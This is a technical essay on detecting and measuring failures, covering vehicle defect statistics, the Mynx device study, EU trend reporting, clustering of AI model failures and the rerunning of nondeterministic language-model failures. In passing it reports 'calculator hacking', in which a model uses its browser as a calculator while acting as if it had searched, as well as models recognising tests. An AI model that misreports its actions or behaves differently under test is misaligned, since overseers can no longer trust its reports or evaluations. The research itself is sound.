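Four of the five tests worked on counts of complaints, claims and similar records. Crow-AMSAA fits a curve to cumulative failures to show whether the failure rate is rising. Mahalanobis distance measures how far one vehicle's figures, taken together, are from the typical combination. Logistic regression estimates the chance of an outcome from several inputs, and NHTSA applied it to deaths and injuries. The audit describes the fourth only as a "probability measure". The fifth test, a text filter based on a program called CRM-114, picked out written field reports for staff to read.

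The outside statisticians the auditors consulted approved of using several tests. Their main criticism was that NHTSA had no consistent base case, a model of the results expected if no vehicle had a defect. Without one, staff could rank the scores but couldn't tell which were higher than chance would produce.

In a 2011 analysis, the Chevrolet Cobalt ranked fourth for fatal incidents, second for injury incidents and 15th for consumer complaints among 22 vehicles with possible air bag problems. Because some vehicle must rank second in any such list, NHTSA could not tell from the ranking alone whether the Cobalt's injury count was unusually high. It also needed to know how many injuries to expect from the same number of Cobalts with non-defective air bags, and how much that number normally varies.

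Looking only for a rising trend can also miss a design fault. In 2010 a screener considered reviving the rejected proposal to investigate the Cobalt and the Saturn Ion, but dropped the idea after an air bag investigator found that the complaint rate was falling. If a fault is present from the first day of sale, complaints about it may stay level or fall while remaining far above normal. A CUSUM with a base rate from comparable cars could detect such a fault.

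NHTSA had also done little to find out whether its tests worked. It had tried only one of the four count-based tests on data held back from the original analysis, and only when it introduced that test. It had not tested the text filter this way since 2009. An outside review in 2008 was too limited to reach a conclusion about effectiveness. Staff who interpreted the results told the auditors they had no training in statistics. Management did not regard it as a problem that one test gave different results on different runs, although its developer said the same data in the same order should always give the same result.

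DOT OIG recommended that NHTSA work out which scores were statistically significant, test its methods regularly on held-out data, and bring in outside experts, and NHTSA agreed.

NHTSA has only partly disclosed what replaced the five tests. In its 2020 account of the process, it says that statisticians in a Trend Analysis Division use "predictive modeling and time series analysis" to find outliers, and that external experts have vetted its processes. The account doesn't name a particular test or describe a base case, so outsiders can't judge whether the central criticism still applies. The agency may also be relying less on counts. In comments on the reporting rules, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), an industry group, quotes NHTSA as having determined that reports on individual incidents are the most likely to reveal early signals. Better statistics can't remove the delay in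 receiving the counts, most of which still arrived quarterly, according to NHTSA's *Reporting of Information and Documents About Potential Defects* (2025).

### An outside alarm system for car complaints

NHTSA publishes the complaints it receives, so others can build alarms from them. In *A Check Engine Light for the Automotive Industry*, Jones, Kempegowda and colleagues analysed about two million complaints filed between 1995 and October 2025. Without fleet sizes, they used disproportionality, comparing each vehicle's share of the complaints about a component with that component's share of all complaints. Their program raises an alarm when the result over a rolling 180-day window is well above its historical level.

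The program flagged 19 of the 24 vehicles in the GM ignition switch recalls before GM recalled them, on average 7.4 years earlier. But it raised 15,490 alarms on NHTSA complaints in total, or about ten a week, whereas NHTSA opened 38 investigations in the year to March 2026. The alarms covered 1,882 models, or about eight per model, and half of them involved eight complaints or fewer. With so many alarms, many cars that were never recalled must also have had an early one.

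To settle the matter, we would need to know how often the program flagged similar cars without the faulty switch. Jones, Kempegowda and colleagues acknowledge that, for most alarms, they don't know whether the alarm was real. They also acknowledge that many alarms never led to a recall and that many recalls came without a rise in complaints. Their system could still help an investigator decide which complaints to read first.

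### The Mynx study

Records that cover nearly every patient remove much of this uncertainty. The Mynx seals the hole left in the thigh artery when doctors go through it to open a narrowed heart artery. Some people already suspected that the device caused more complications than its rivals. Resnic, Majithia and colleagues (2017) tested this suspicion in *Registry-Based Prospective, Active Surveillance of Medical-Device Safety*, using a national registry of these heart procedures. They used a monitoring system called DELTA to compare 73,124 patients who received a Mynx between January 2011 and September 2013 with similar patients who received another closure device.

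| Outcome | Mynx | Other devices | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any vascular complication | 1.2% | 0.8% | 1.59 (1.42 to 1.78) |
| Bleeding at the access site | 0.4% | 0.3% | 1.34 (1.10 to 1.62) |
| Blood transfusion | 1.8% | 1.5% | 1.23 (1.13 to 1.34) |

The method handles each of the problems above well. Hospitals record the procedures whether or not anything goes wrong, so the exposure is known and nobody has to guess a reporting rate. The base rate comes from matched patients treated within six months of each other. The system matched them on 15 characteristics, including age, sex, diabetes and how urgent the procedure was (Majithia, Matheny and colleagues, *Impact of early surveillance on safety signal identification in the CathPCI DELTA*).

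DELTA repeated the analysis every quarter and adjusted its limits with a version of the O'Brien-Fleming method, which is very strict at first and relaxes as data build up. In the standard form, with five planned checks and a 5% overall chance of a false alarm, the p-value must be below about 0.000005 at the first check and about 0.04 at the last. This allows an extreme early result to stop the study without letting an ordinary run of bad luck do so.

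The alert for vascular complications came after nine months. All the study's alerts were then confirmed in a separate group of 48,992 patients treated between April 2014 and September 2015. This was a strong form of the holdout check because the patients were new and the hypotheses were fixed in advance.

Majithia and colleagues re-ran the analysis with earlier records, starting in July 2009, which brought the total to 109,857 Mynx patients. The alert came in the third quarter of 2010, 12 months earlier than in the original study. During those 12 months, 24,949 more patients received the device. At the measured difference of 0.47 percentage points, that means about 117 extra complications.

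The paper estimates that recalling the Mynx after the first alert might have avoided between 952 and 1,035 complications, which seems too high. Even across all 109,857 patients, the excess compared with other devices is only about 516 complications. The paper's estimate would require patients to have had no complications with whatever replaced the Mynx.

The registry also followed patients only until they left hospital and did not record exactly where doctors had punctured the artery, which could affect the risk. With this many patients, a difference too small to matter can be statistically significant, so Majithia and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand how large a risk would prompt action. Since the researchers chose a device that was already under suspicion, the study doesn't show how many false alarms DELTA would raise if it were used to monitor every device in the registry.

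### The European duty to report trends

*Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) requires medical device manufacturers to look for this kind of change in their surveillance data and report it in accordance with Article 88. That article covers statistically significant increases in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side effects. Serious incidents fall under a separate duty. An increase is reportable only if it could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks and has led, or may lead, to unacceptable risk.

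MDCG's *Questions and Answers on Trend Reporting* (2025), a draft from the group that represents member states on device rules, gives examples of trends, such as skin rashes from an adhesive patch becoming more frequent than the company had stated, or mild eye irritation progressing to scratches on the cornea. Manufacturers should count incidents worldwide, but they report a trend to European authorities only if at least one incident happened where the rules apply.

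The manufacturer sets the baseline by stating in its technical documents how often each kind of incident should occur. Its surveillance plan specifies the statistical method and the observation period. The draft refers manufacturers to technical guidance but lets them choose the method that suits their data. Recording these choices in advance makes them harder to change later. But if a manufacturer records a baseline of four incidents a month when the true normal rate is two, the rate could double without exceeding the baseline. Authorities can assess a trend report and demand action, but they receive it only after the manufacturer has found a trend by its own rules and completed a preliminary analysis.

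A new kind of incident has no baseline. MDCG tells manufacturers to analyse it, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and then add an expected frequency to their documents. If they base that frequency on the first few months of a real defect, they will count the defect's incidents as part of the normal rate.

The draft's test for a successful repair is also weak. It suggests that a company may treat a correction as effective when, for example, incidents have fallen below the threshold and no new countries are affected. For the product with two failures in a normal month and an alarm at six, if a defect doubles the failure rate and is never repaired, the next month's count will still be below six 79% of the time. A CUSUM started after the repair would be a better check.

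Article 90, in the regulation's chapter on *Post-Market Surveillance, Vigilance and Market Surveillance* (2020), requires the European Commission and the member states to actively monitor the EU's central device database for trends, patterns or signals that may reveal new risks. If they find a previously unknown risk, or find that an expected risk has become common enough to change the balance of benefits and risks, the responsible authority informs the manufacturer, which must correct the problem. This monitoring could catch trends that a generous baseline hides, as well as faults shared by several companies' products. But when MDCG wrote its draft in September 2025, the database was not yet fully working, and manufacturers were still sending their trend reports to national authorities.

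## Grouping model failures by what they share

A company tracking skin rashes from an adhesive patch knows what to count, but the developer of a general-purpose AI model often doesn't. The developer may have thousands of failed conversations, or logs from agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps using software tools), without a list of the faults behind them. It can't write a case definition for a fault it hasn't noticed. It can instead use software to group the failures into clusters, then look for what the failures in each cluster have in common.

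### From raw logs to named clusters

A random sample of conversations will miss most rare failures, so it makes more sense to keep every known failure and sample only the successes. Limiting the number of conversations per user also helps, because one person who retries a request 50 times can otherwise produce a whole cluster.

A language model then writes a short description of each failure. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this for agents working on test tasks. The system records what the agent did wrong or left out, at what stage and under what condition, and what it should have done instead. The describing model can misread a log, so each description needs a link to the original log.

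Next, an embedding model turns each description into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\text{sim}(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Descriptions of agent failures all resemble one another somewhat, so ProbeAgent subtracts the average vector first to make the differences stand out.

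Clustering software then looks for groups of similar vectors. With k-means, a common method, the developer chooses the number of clusters, and every failure goes into one of them even if it resembles nothing else. Another method, HDBSCAN, groups failures only where many lie close together and leaves the others unassigned. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied HDBSCAN to wrong answers from language models and left between 32% and 51% of the failures unassigned, depending on the model. Those failures may be isolated, or they may be the only examples so far of a rare systematic fault.

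A language model can also group failures without embeddings. In *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026), a model reads the log of each failure, describes the most likely mechanism and compares it with the descriptions of existing clusters. If none fits, it starts a new cluster. This can preserve details that embeddings would blur, but the clusters may depend on the order in which the model reads the failures.

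Finally, a model or a person names each cluster, usually after reading a few examples. These names can easily be too broad. To prevent this, ProbeLLM pairs failures at the edge of a cluster with the most similar questions that the tested model answered correctly, which shows where the failure stops. People should still check the names. When two people checked 30 of ProbeAgent's failures, they accepted the assigned description 90% of the time, but they also accepted a similar description from another cluster 17% of the time.

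### Topic, condition or error

The embedded text determines what the failures in each cluster have in common. Embedding only the prompts groups failures by topic, which can mix several kinds of error, so ProbeLLM adds a description of how the answer differed from the correct one. For conversations without a known correct answer, *Monitoring LLM Safety with BERTopic* (Prakash, 2026) suggests embedding the prompt together with the response. The response alone loses the user's intent, but when both are included, long conversations may have to be cut to fit the embedding model's input limit.

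An example from *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) shows the difference between clustering failures by topic and by error. Asked whether London or Montreal is further north, GPT-5 answered Montreal. It also answered that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris would go south. Both answers are wrong, and both place the colder city further north. Clustering by topic would put them with every other geography mistake, while clustering by error might reveal the possible confusion of cold with north.

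Grouping failures by outcome can be as misleading as grouping them by topic. In ProbeAgent, 264 of 961 failures fell under the broad category of incomplete work, but they were spread across 163 clusters when grouped by cause. Some agents planned an action and never carried it out, while others kept researching until time ran out and never created the file. These problems need different fixes. But 163 clusters are a lot to read. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) examined 900 agent runs and described only four recurring patterns, such as guessing how a database is organised instead of checking.

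| Cluster by | Example | Can a successful conversation belong to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Questions about tax | Yes |
| Triggering condition | The user attached a scanned form | Yes |
| Error | The model made up a form number | No |

The last column matters because a developer can calculate a failure rate only for a group that could also contain successes. A cluster based on an error may explain how the model fails, but the developer still has to find a condition that precedes the error and count how often the model succeeds under that condition.

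### The same conditions among successes

Suppose a model handles a million conversations in a month and 5,000 of them fail. A clustering tool puts 2,000 of the failures, or 40%, in a group about tax. The developer can't conclude from this cluster that the model is bad at tax without knowing how many of the successful conversations were also about tax.

| Share of all traffic about tax | Failure rate for tax | Failure rate for everything else | Tax compared with the rest |
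|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.5% | 0.5% | The same |
| 10% | 2% | 0.33% | Six times as high |
| 70% | 0.29% | 1% | Less than a third |

The 5,000 failures are the same in every row. If 40% of all traffic is about tax, the cluster reflects what people ask about. If 70% is, the model is better at tax than at other subjects, even though tax forms the largest cluster of failures. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{failure} \mid \text{tax})}{P(\text{failure})} = \frac{P(\text{tax} \mid \text{failure})}{P(\text{tax})}.$$

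The right-hand side is the share of failures about tax divided by the share of traffic about tax. The developer can estimate the share of traffic from a random sample of successes, because failures are so rare that the share among successes is almost the same. A sample of 1,000 gives a figure of 40% to within about three percentage points. The same model should classify the failures and the successes, or a difference in labelling could look like a difference in performance. If the failures come from complaints, the developer also has to ask whether people with tax questions are more likely to complain.

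A topic with an average failure rate can still contain a fault. Suppose 400,000 conversations, or 40% of traffic, are about tax, and 2,000 of them fail, which matches the average rate of 0.5%. If 4,000 of the tax conversations include a scanned form and 400 of those fail, their failure rate is 10%, or 20 times the average. The problem is hidden in the total because the other tax conversations fail at a rate of only 0.4%.

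### Clio and the privacy of conversations

A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by clustering all conversations, successful or not, and calculating a failure rate for each cluster. Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) works this way. A model extracts attributes of each conversation, such as its topic and language. Clio then embeds one attribute, usually the topic or task, groups the conversations with k-means, names the groups and arranges them in a hierarchy that analysts can browse. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

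In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio identified the correct broad category with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. The test measured sorting by topic, so it doesn't show how well Clio would sort failures by cause.

Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to find systematic errors in Anthropic's safety classifiers, which flag harmful conversations. They had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures generally agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but they differed in some clusters. The classifiers often flagged harmless advice on CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They also often missed translations of sexually explicit material, which Anthropic's rules prohibit. Any one of these mistakes could have looked like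 an isolated glitch on its own. But the method treats the model's ratings as correct, so it can't reveal mistakes that the ratings and the classifiers share.

Clio lets analysts see patterns without reading individual conversations. Models leave private details out of the summaries, and Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts. A final check removes any cluster whose summary still contains private information. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, no private data remained in the clusters.

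The minimum cluster size protects privacy but hides rare failures. With 100,000 conversations and a minimum of 50 per cluster, a pattern that occurs less than once in 2,000 conversations will usually disappear. For safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum and lets only a small number of staff see the results.

These protections reduce the risk but don't guarantee privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes how to extract private information from such summaries. *Urania* (2025) introduced a pipeline with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one conversation can affect the output. The pipeline uses only keywords that several conversations share, so it too is poorly suited to finding a failure that has happened once or twice.

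### Searching for groups with high error rates

Slice discovery automates the comparison between failures and successes. It searches inputs whose correct answers are known for a slice, a group that shares a recognisable feature and on which the model does unusually badly. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) requires the average error in a slice to exceed the overall average by a chosen margin.

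The first methods mostly searched tables and other data with labelled features. Later methods searched images, where the weak group often has no label. In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe models that detected collapsed lungs on X-rays by relying on chest drains, which doctors insert as treatment. These models often failed on patients without a drain, who most needed a diagnosis. To measure how often software could find such weaknesses, the researchers prepared 1,235 tests using photographs, X-rays and brain recordings, each with a known weak group. Their method, Domino, found 36% of the groups, while earlier methods found at most 23%.

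People also have to work out what the members of a slice have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed 15 computer science students sets of 20 photographs and asked them to describe where an object-detection model did badly. The researchers then tested each description on new photographs that matched it, and counted it as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points lower than usual.

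| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot, another slice discovery method | 49% |
| Random sample of errors | 35% |

A description that fitted most of the 20 photographs was no more likely to be correct than one that fitted fewer. Three students described each slice, and all three descriptions were equivalent for only 25% of the slices that the two methods produced.

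*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) gives one reason such descriptions can be wrong. The software looks for errors, so it may select the worst examples from a group that the model usually handles well. Twenty failed conversations about inheritance tax may look like a fault even if the model answers 99% of such questions correctly. The remedy is to collect all the conversations about inheritance tax and recalculate the failure rate.

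More recent work extends these methods. *BehaviorBox* (2025) applies slice finding to differences between language models. *HiBug2* (2025), which still concerns images, tags every input first and then searches combinations of tags. Tags are easier to interpret than unnamed clusters, but the number of combinations grows quickly, since 30 tags can form 4,060 groups of three. *CB-SLICE* (2026) measures both how many of a slice's ten strongest members belong to the known weak group and how much of that group the slice contains. Both measures are necessary because all ten could belong to a group of 1,000 while the slice misses the other 990.

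With thousands of possible groups, some will have high error rates by chance. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) examined this problem in *Measurement Under Selection*, using three sets of questions for Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic language model. Two sets came from the public benchmarks MuSiQue and LongBench v2. They wrote the third themselves, and in it the model had to find a code in linked tables. It got 52 of 80 questions wrong when the answer required a long chain of lookups, and 6 of 80 wrong when the chain was short.

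The JANUS method starts with a fixed list of features, such as a long chain. It shuffles each label at random among the questions to measure how large a difference chance can produce. If an observed difference is large enough, JANUS tests it again on held-back questions. The table compares the results with those of SliceLine, a program that searches for groups with high error rates.

| Questions | Overall error rate | Error rate in groups SliceLine found | Patterns JANUS confirmed |
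|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 36% | 88–95% | 6 |
| MuSiQue | 44% | 55–57% | 0 |
| LongBench v2 | 51% | 85–93% | 0 |

The zeros do not show that the errors on the public benchmarks were random. In simulations with samples of these sizes, JANUS confirmed a real difference of ten percentage points less than 4% of the time. Shuffling the labels had no clear advantage over the false discovery rate method from the previous section, which selected the same six patterns and produced fewer false alarms in simulations where no pattern existed.

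A person can help the software by confirming which errors belong together. Zhang and colleagues tested this approach on toxic online comments, using the dataset's labels in place of a person's answers. The software needed only a few hundred answers for groups with a common vocabulary, such as comments about women or Christians. For some groups based on readers' reactions, such as sadness, it hardly improved with fewer than 1,000 answers. This is discouraging for finding a fault that produces the same error across many subjects, since those failures may have few words in common.

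### Matching reports in the AI Incident Database

People outside the company rarely have its logs, but they can compare public reports. Editors of the AI Incident Database decide by hand whether each new report concerns an incident already on file. In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) tested whether embeddings could suggest the matching incident. They split 3,805 reports about 815 incidents into 75% for training, 12.5% for validation and 12.5% (475 reports) for testing. For each test report, the software ranked the incidents by their similarity to it.

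The correct incident was among the top three 98.2% of the time and among the top ten 99.0%. With titles alone, the top-three figure fell to 77.2%. A standard keyword search of the full text reached only 58.4%, probably because journalists describe the same event in different words and with different details. For example, one headline about an Amazon warehouse mentions 54 workers treated after a release of bear repellent, while another mentions 24 workers going to hospital.

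These figures apply only to reports about known incidents, because every test report had a correct match in the database. The study doesn't show how well the software would recognise a new incident, for which even the closest match is wrong. The database had almost five reports per incident on average, so the training data probably included other reports about the same incident for many test reports. When the researchers trained the software on only the earliest 571 training reports, top-three accuracy was 92.1%. It was 95.3% with all 2,855, but dipped to 88.3% at a size in between.

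Two similar reports may describe the same event or separate events with the same cause. If a chatbot gives the same dangerous advice to two people, the reports may be nearly identical, but there are two incidents. The database has a separate category, called a variant, for events with similar causes and harms, so an editor who sees a close match still has to decide whether it is another report of the same event or a variant.

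### Checking that a cluster is real

Some clustering methods will produce clusters even from failures that have nothing in common. One check is to repeat the clustering on many random subsets of the failures and see whether the same failures are still grouped together. If two failures are grouped together in 90 of the 100 runs that include both, their grouping probably doesn't depend on a few odd examples, but it probably does if they are grouped together in only 30.

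The settings need the same treatment. ProbeAgent normally requires the failures in a cluster to resemble one another more than they resemble any failure outside it. With a strict version of this rule, 961 failures formed 505 clusters. Without the rule, they formed 23, one of which contained 650 failures, because a chain of similar pairs can connect failures that have little in common. The number of clusters depends heavily on the method, so it is a poor measure of how many faults a model has. A stable cluster doesn't necessarily indicate a fault either, since questions about tax may cluster together every time even if the model answers them perfectly.

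A raised failure rate should also persist in fresh data. In a separate analysis of LongBench v2, Repantis and colleagues found that one of 34 patterns exceeded the level chance reaches 5% of the time, though one or two should do so by luck. That pattern's difference in error rates fell from 36 percentage points in the original questions to five in the held-back ones. For a product in use, later conversations provide the fresh data. But if the developer has since changed the product, a cluster may disappear because the change fixed a real fault.

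The most demanding test of a cluster's description is whether it predicts new failures. When ProbeAgent matched descriptions to failures held back from the analysis, a model acting as judge agreed with 88.5% of the matches. This figure leaves out failures that matched no description, and it shows only that the descriptions can be used to recognise failures after they have happened.

ProbeAgent therefore tested some explanations by building new tasks with the same suspected trigger but different subject matter, data or file formats. For example, if an agent had failed to save a spreadsheet analysis, a new task might require it to save the result of a database query. An explanation passed if the same error recurred in at least two-thirds of the new tasks, with a minimum of three tasks.

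| Result | Explanations tested |
|---|---|
| Error recurred in at least two-thirds of the new tasks | 20 |
| Error recurred in fewer | 26 |
| Error never recurred | 48 |
| Fewer than three new tasks | 25 |

Among the 94 explanations with enough tests, about half never predicted another failure and about one in five passed. A failure may still be systematic even if its explanation fails this test, because the explanation may be wrong about the trigger. An agent may also succeed by chance on a task it often fails, so a few attempts can miss a real fault.

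A developer can run a similar test on ordinary traffic by writing down the prediction first. In the tax example, the developer might predict at least five failures in the next 100 conversations that include a scanned tax form. The chance of seeing five or more is about 98% if the failure rate for such conversations is 10%, but less than 0.02% if it is the usual 0.5%.

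## Reproducing a failure when the model's output varies

In the tax example, a conversation with a scanned form fails only one time in ten. If a developer receives a complaint about such a conversation, tries the same form once and gets a correct answer, they have learned almost nothing. An ordinary program normally gives the same result for the same input under the same conditions, so a bug that doesn't recur suggests that the conditions have changed, but a language model may give a better answer the second time even if nothing has changed.

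### Why the same prompt can succeed and then fail

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software usually picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. If the correct form number has a probability of 90% and a wrong one 10%, about one answer in ten will give the wrong number, and the rest of that answer will build on it.

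In an agent, a different token can lead to a different action. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give the example of a customer support agent that receives the same message three times. On one run it asks a question, on another it checks the account, and on a third it recommends passing the case to a person. Each run then has different information, so the runs diverge further.

The temperature setting controls how randomly the software chooses each token. At zero, it always takes the most probable one. The answers can still differ, which Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces to rounding. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together as a batch, and the size of the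 batch can change the order of the additions. Because that size depends on how busy the server is, other people's requests can slightly change the token probabilities in yours. If the top two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one the software takes.

According to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero gave 80 different answers. Rewriting the calculations so that batch size did not affect the results made all 1,000 answers identical. The number and type of chips also affect the output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports the largest effects in reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, because a rounding difference in an early token can change the reasoning that follows.

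### What to save for a replay

The table lists what a developer needs to replay a failure. It is based partly on Hydari and Iqbal's list of sources of variation.

| What to save | What could otherwise differ |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | The developer may have updated the model under the same name |
| System prompt | One added line can change the answers |
| Earlier turns, retrieved documents and memory | The same question may arrive with a different history |
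| Available tools and the results they returned | Web pages, files and databases change |
| Sampling settings, including the temperature and the seed that starts the random sequence | The random choices come out differently |
| Server, chip type, software version and batch size | The rounding changes |

The log should contain what the model received, which may differ from what the user saw. The Claude Code bug of March 2026 removed the model's earlier reasoning from the input the program sent to the model. Anyone who replayed the conversation with that reasoning intact would have seen the model work normally.

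An exact replay helps an engineer find the step that went wrong, but it can't show how often the failure happens. If everything is fixed, including the seed and the rounding, 100 replays will all produce the same result. The engineer can measure the failure rate by letting the random choices vary while holding everything else constant.

### Rerunning the input ten times

The common rule of calling a failure systematic only if it happens in all ten reruns of the input rejects most real faults. Even a fault that appears in 90% of runs will appear in all ten only 35% of the time.

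A milder version dismisses the complaint if none of the ten runs fails. If each run fails with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent runs all succeed is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

For a failure rate of 5% and ten runs, that is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. The developer would therefore dismiss a fault that affects one run in 20 more often than not. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires

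$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} = 58.4,$$

or 59 runs. At a failure rate of 1% it takes 299 runs, and at 0.1% about 3,000.

The same formula gives an upper bound when no run fails. The 95% bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
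| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% |

Published safety tests that find no failures often report only that count, without an upper bound on the failure rate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study that found no misgrading in 2,800 runs of an OpenAI model trained against scheming. By the formula above, that result is compatible with a misgrading rate of up to about one in 900.

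The developer should leave the failure that prompted the complaint out of the count. They are rerunning this input because it failed, so counting that failure along with 10 reruns would give a failure rate of at least one in 11 for every complaint, even when the failure was an isolated glitch.

A developer needs to know the usual failure rate to judge whether a second failure suggests a systematic problem. Suppose similar requests normally fail 0.5% of the time, and this one fails twice in 59 reruns. At the normal rate, two or more failures would occur about 3.5% of the time. That result is worth following up, though a team that reruns many complaints will often see it by chance.

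All these figures assume independent runs. Ten reruns in one session may all go to the same server, in which case they provide little evidence about the other servers. Reruns are better spread over separate sessions, times of day and types of hardware.

### Changing the prompt to find the trigger

Once an input fails often enough to measure, the developer can change one part at a time and see which changes stop the failures. The table shows invented results for a French request that includes a scanned form and comes late in a long conversation.

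| Version of the request | Failures in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 20 |
| Typed text instead of the scan | 1 |
| English instead of French | 17 |
| Same request in a new conversation | 2 |

The language probably doesn't matter, because chance easily explains the difference between 20 and 17. The scan and the long conversation both seem necessary. A developer who had started with a simple request and added one feature at a time would have missed this, because neither feature causes many failures without the other. Removing features one at a time misses the opposite case, in which either feature is enough to cause the failure, so both tests are worth running.

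Before releasing a Claude Code instruction that limited answers to 100 words, Anthropic tested it for several weeks and found no loss of quality. Its engineers discovered the 3% drop only during the investigation, when they removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. The company says the instruction reduced quality in combination with other changes to the prompt, so testing it alone might have missed the effect.

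The wording of a request can also be part of the trigger. Suppose that 1% of the ways of phrasing a question always fail and the rest never do. Running one randomly chosen phrasing 100 times has a 1% chance of showing a failure, while running 100 randomly chosen phrasings once each has a 63% chance. If every phrasing instead fails 1% of the time, both plans have a 63% chance. Spreading the runs over many phrasings is therefore a sensible way to look for a failure. Rerunning each phrasing that failed then gives an estimate of its individual failure rate.

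### Comparing two versions

Developers often want to know whether an update made a failure more common. The table shows how many runs each version needs for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the failure rate, with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

| Old failure rate | New failure rate | Runs per version |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | about 80 |
| 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
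| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 23,500 |

The old and new versions of the model should receive the same prompts, at the same time and on the same kind of server. The useful cases are those where only one version fails. If only the old version fails on 12 of 1,000 prompts and only the new version fails on 30, a split that uneven would happen by chance about 1% of the time.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release. Using real conversations also makes the test harder to recognise. A model asked to tell tests from ordinary use labelled at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of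 real conversations.

When the real rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. It predicted the rates themselves less well, and for GPT-5.4 it beat the assumption that nothing would change in only 11 of 20 categories. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2.

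Williams and colleagues found the source of such forecasting errors with a check that any developer can copy. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own past conversations and compared the results with its record in real use. The model and the conversations were the same, so any gap had to come mainly from the test environment. That gap accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. When a failure doesn't recur in testing, the reason may therefore lie more in the test environment than in the model.

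A faithful environment is harder to build when tools are involved, because a new model can't safely repeat an agent's actions on live systems. The researchers instead had another model imitate the tools' responses. When that model had little information, a judge shown one real and one simulated run mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. When it had the original logs, a copy of the code from the right date, past tool responses and read-only network access, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

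Outsiders can attempt a rougher version of this with public conversations. Using 100,000 conversations from the WildChat dataset, Williams and colleagues correctly predicted 64% of the time which of two models would misbehave more.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Some failures are too rare to show up even in a simulation of a million conversations, and researchers have tried to estimate their rates without running the model millions of times.

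The forecasts of Jones and colleagues rest on how the highest elicitation probability, the failure rate of the worst query, grows with the number of queries. If $Q(n)$ is the highest to expect among $n$ queries, it roughly follows

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k},$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants fitted to the ten highest probabilities in the test set. Suppose the highest probability is 0.01% among 100 queries and 0.1% among 1,000. Then $-\ln Q$ has fallen from 9.2 to 6.9, or to three-quarters of its earlier value. If it keeps falling by a quarter for every tenfold increase in queries, the highest probability will be about 0.6% among 10,000 queries and 2% among 100,000. A query that fails one time in 50 is easy to study, even though nobody would have seen it fail in the small test.

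Across all the test sizes tried, forecasts of this highest probability for misuse came within a factor of ten 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error here, and the forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the transformed probabilities. A forecast based on ten values depends heavily on which queries are in the test.

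Later work has mostly estimated how often a known failure occurs for a given prompt. One approach, importance sampling, uses an altered model that fails more often and then corrects for the alteration. If the altered model gives a particular bad answer one time in ten and the real model gives it one time in 100,000, each such answer counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. A hundred such answers in 1,000 runs therefore give the correct rate of one in 100,000. But as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains, the estimate can collapse if the altered model seldom produces one of the ways the real model fails.

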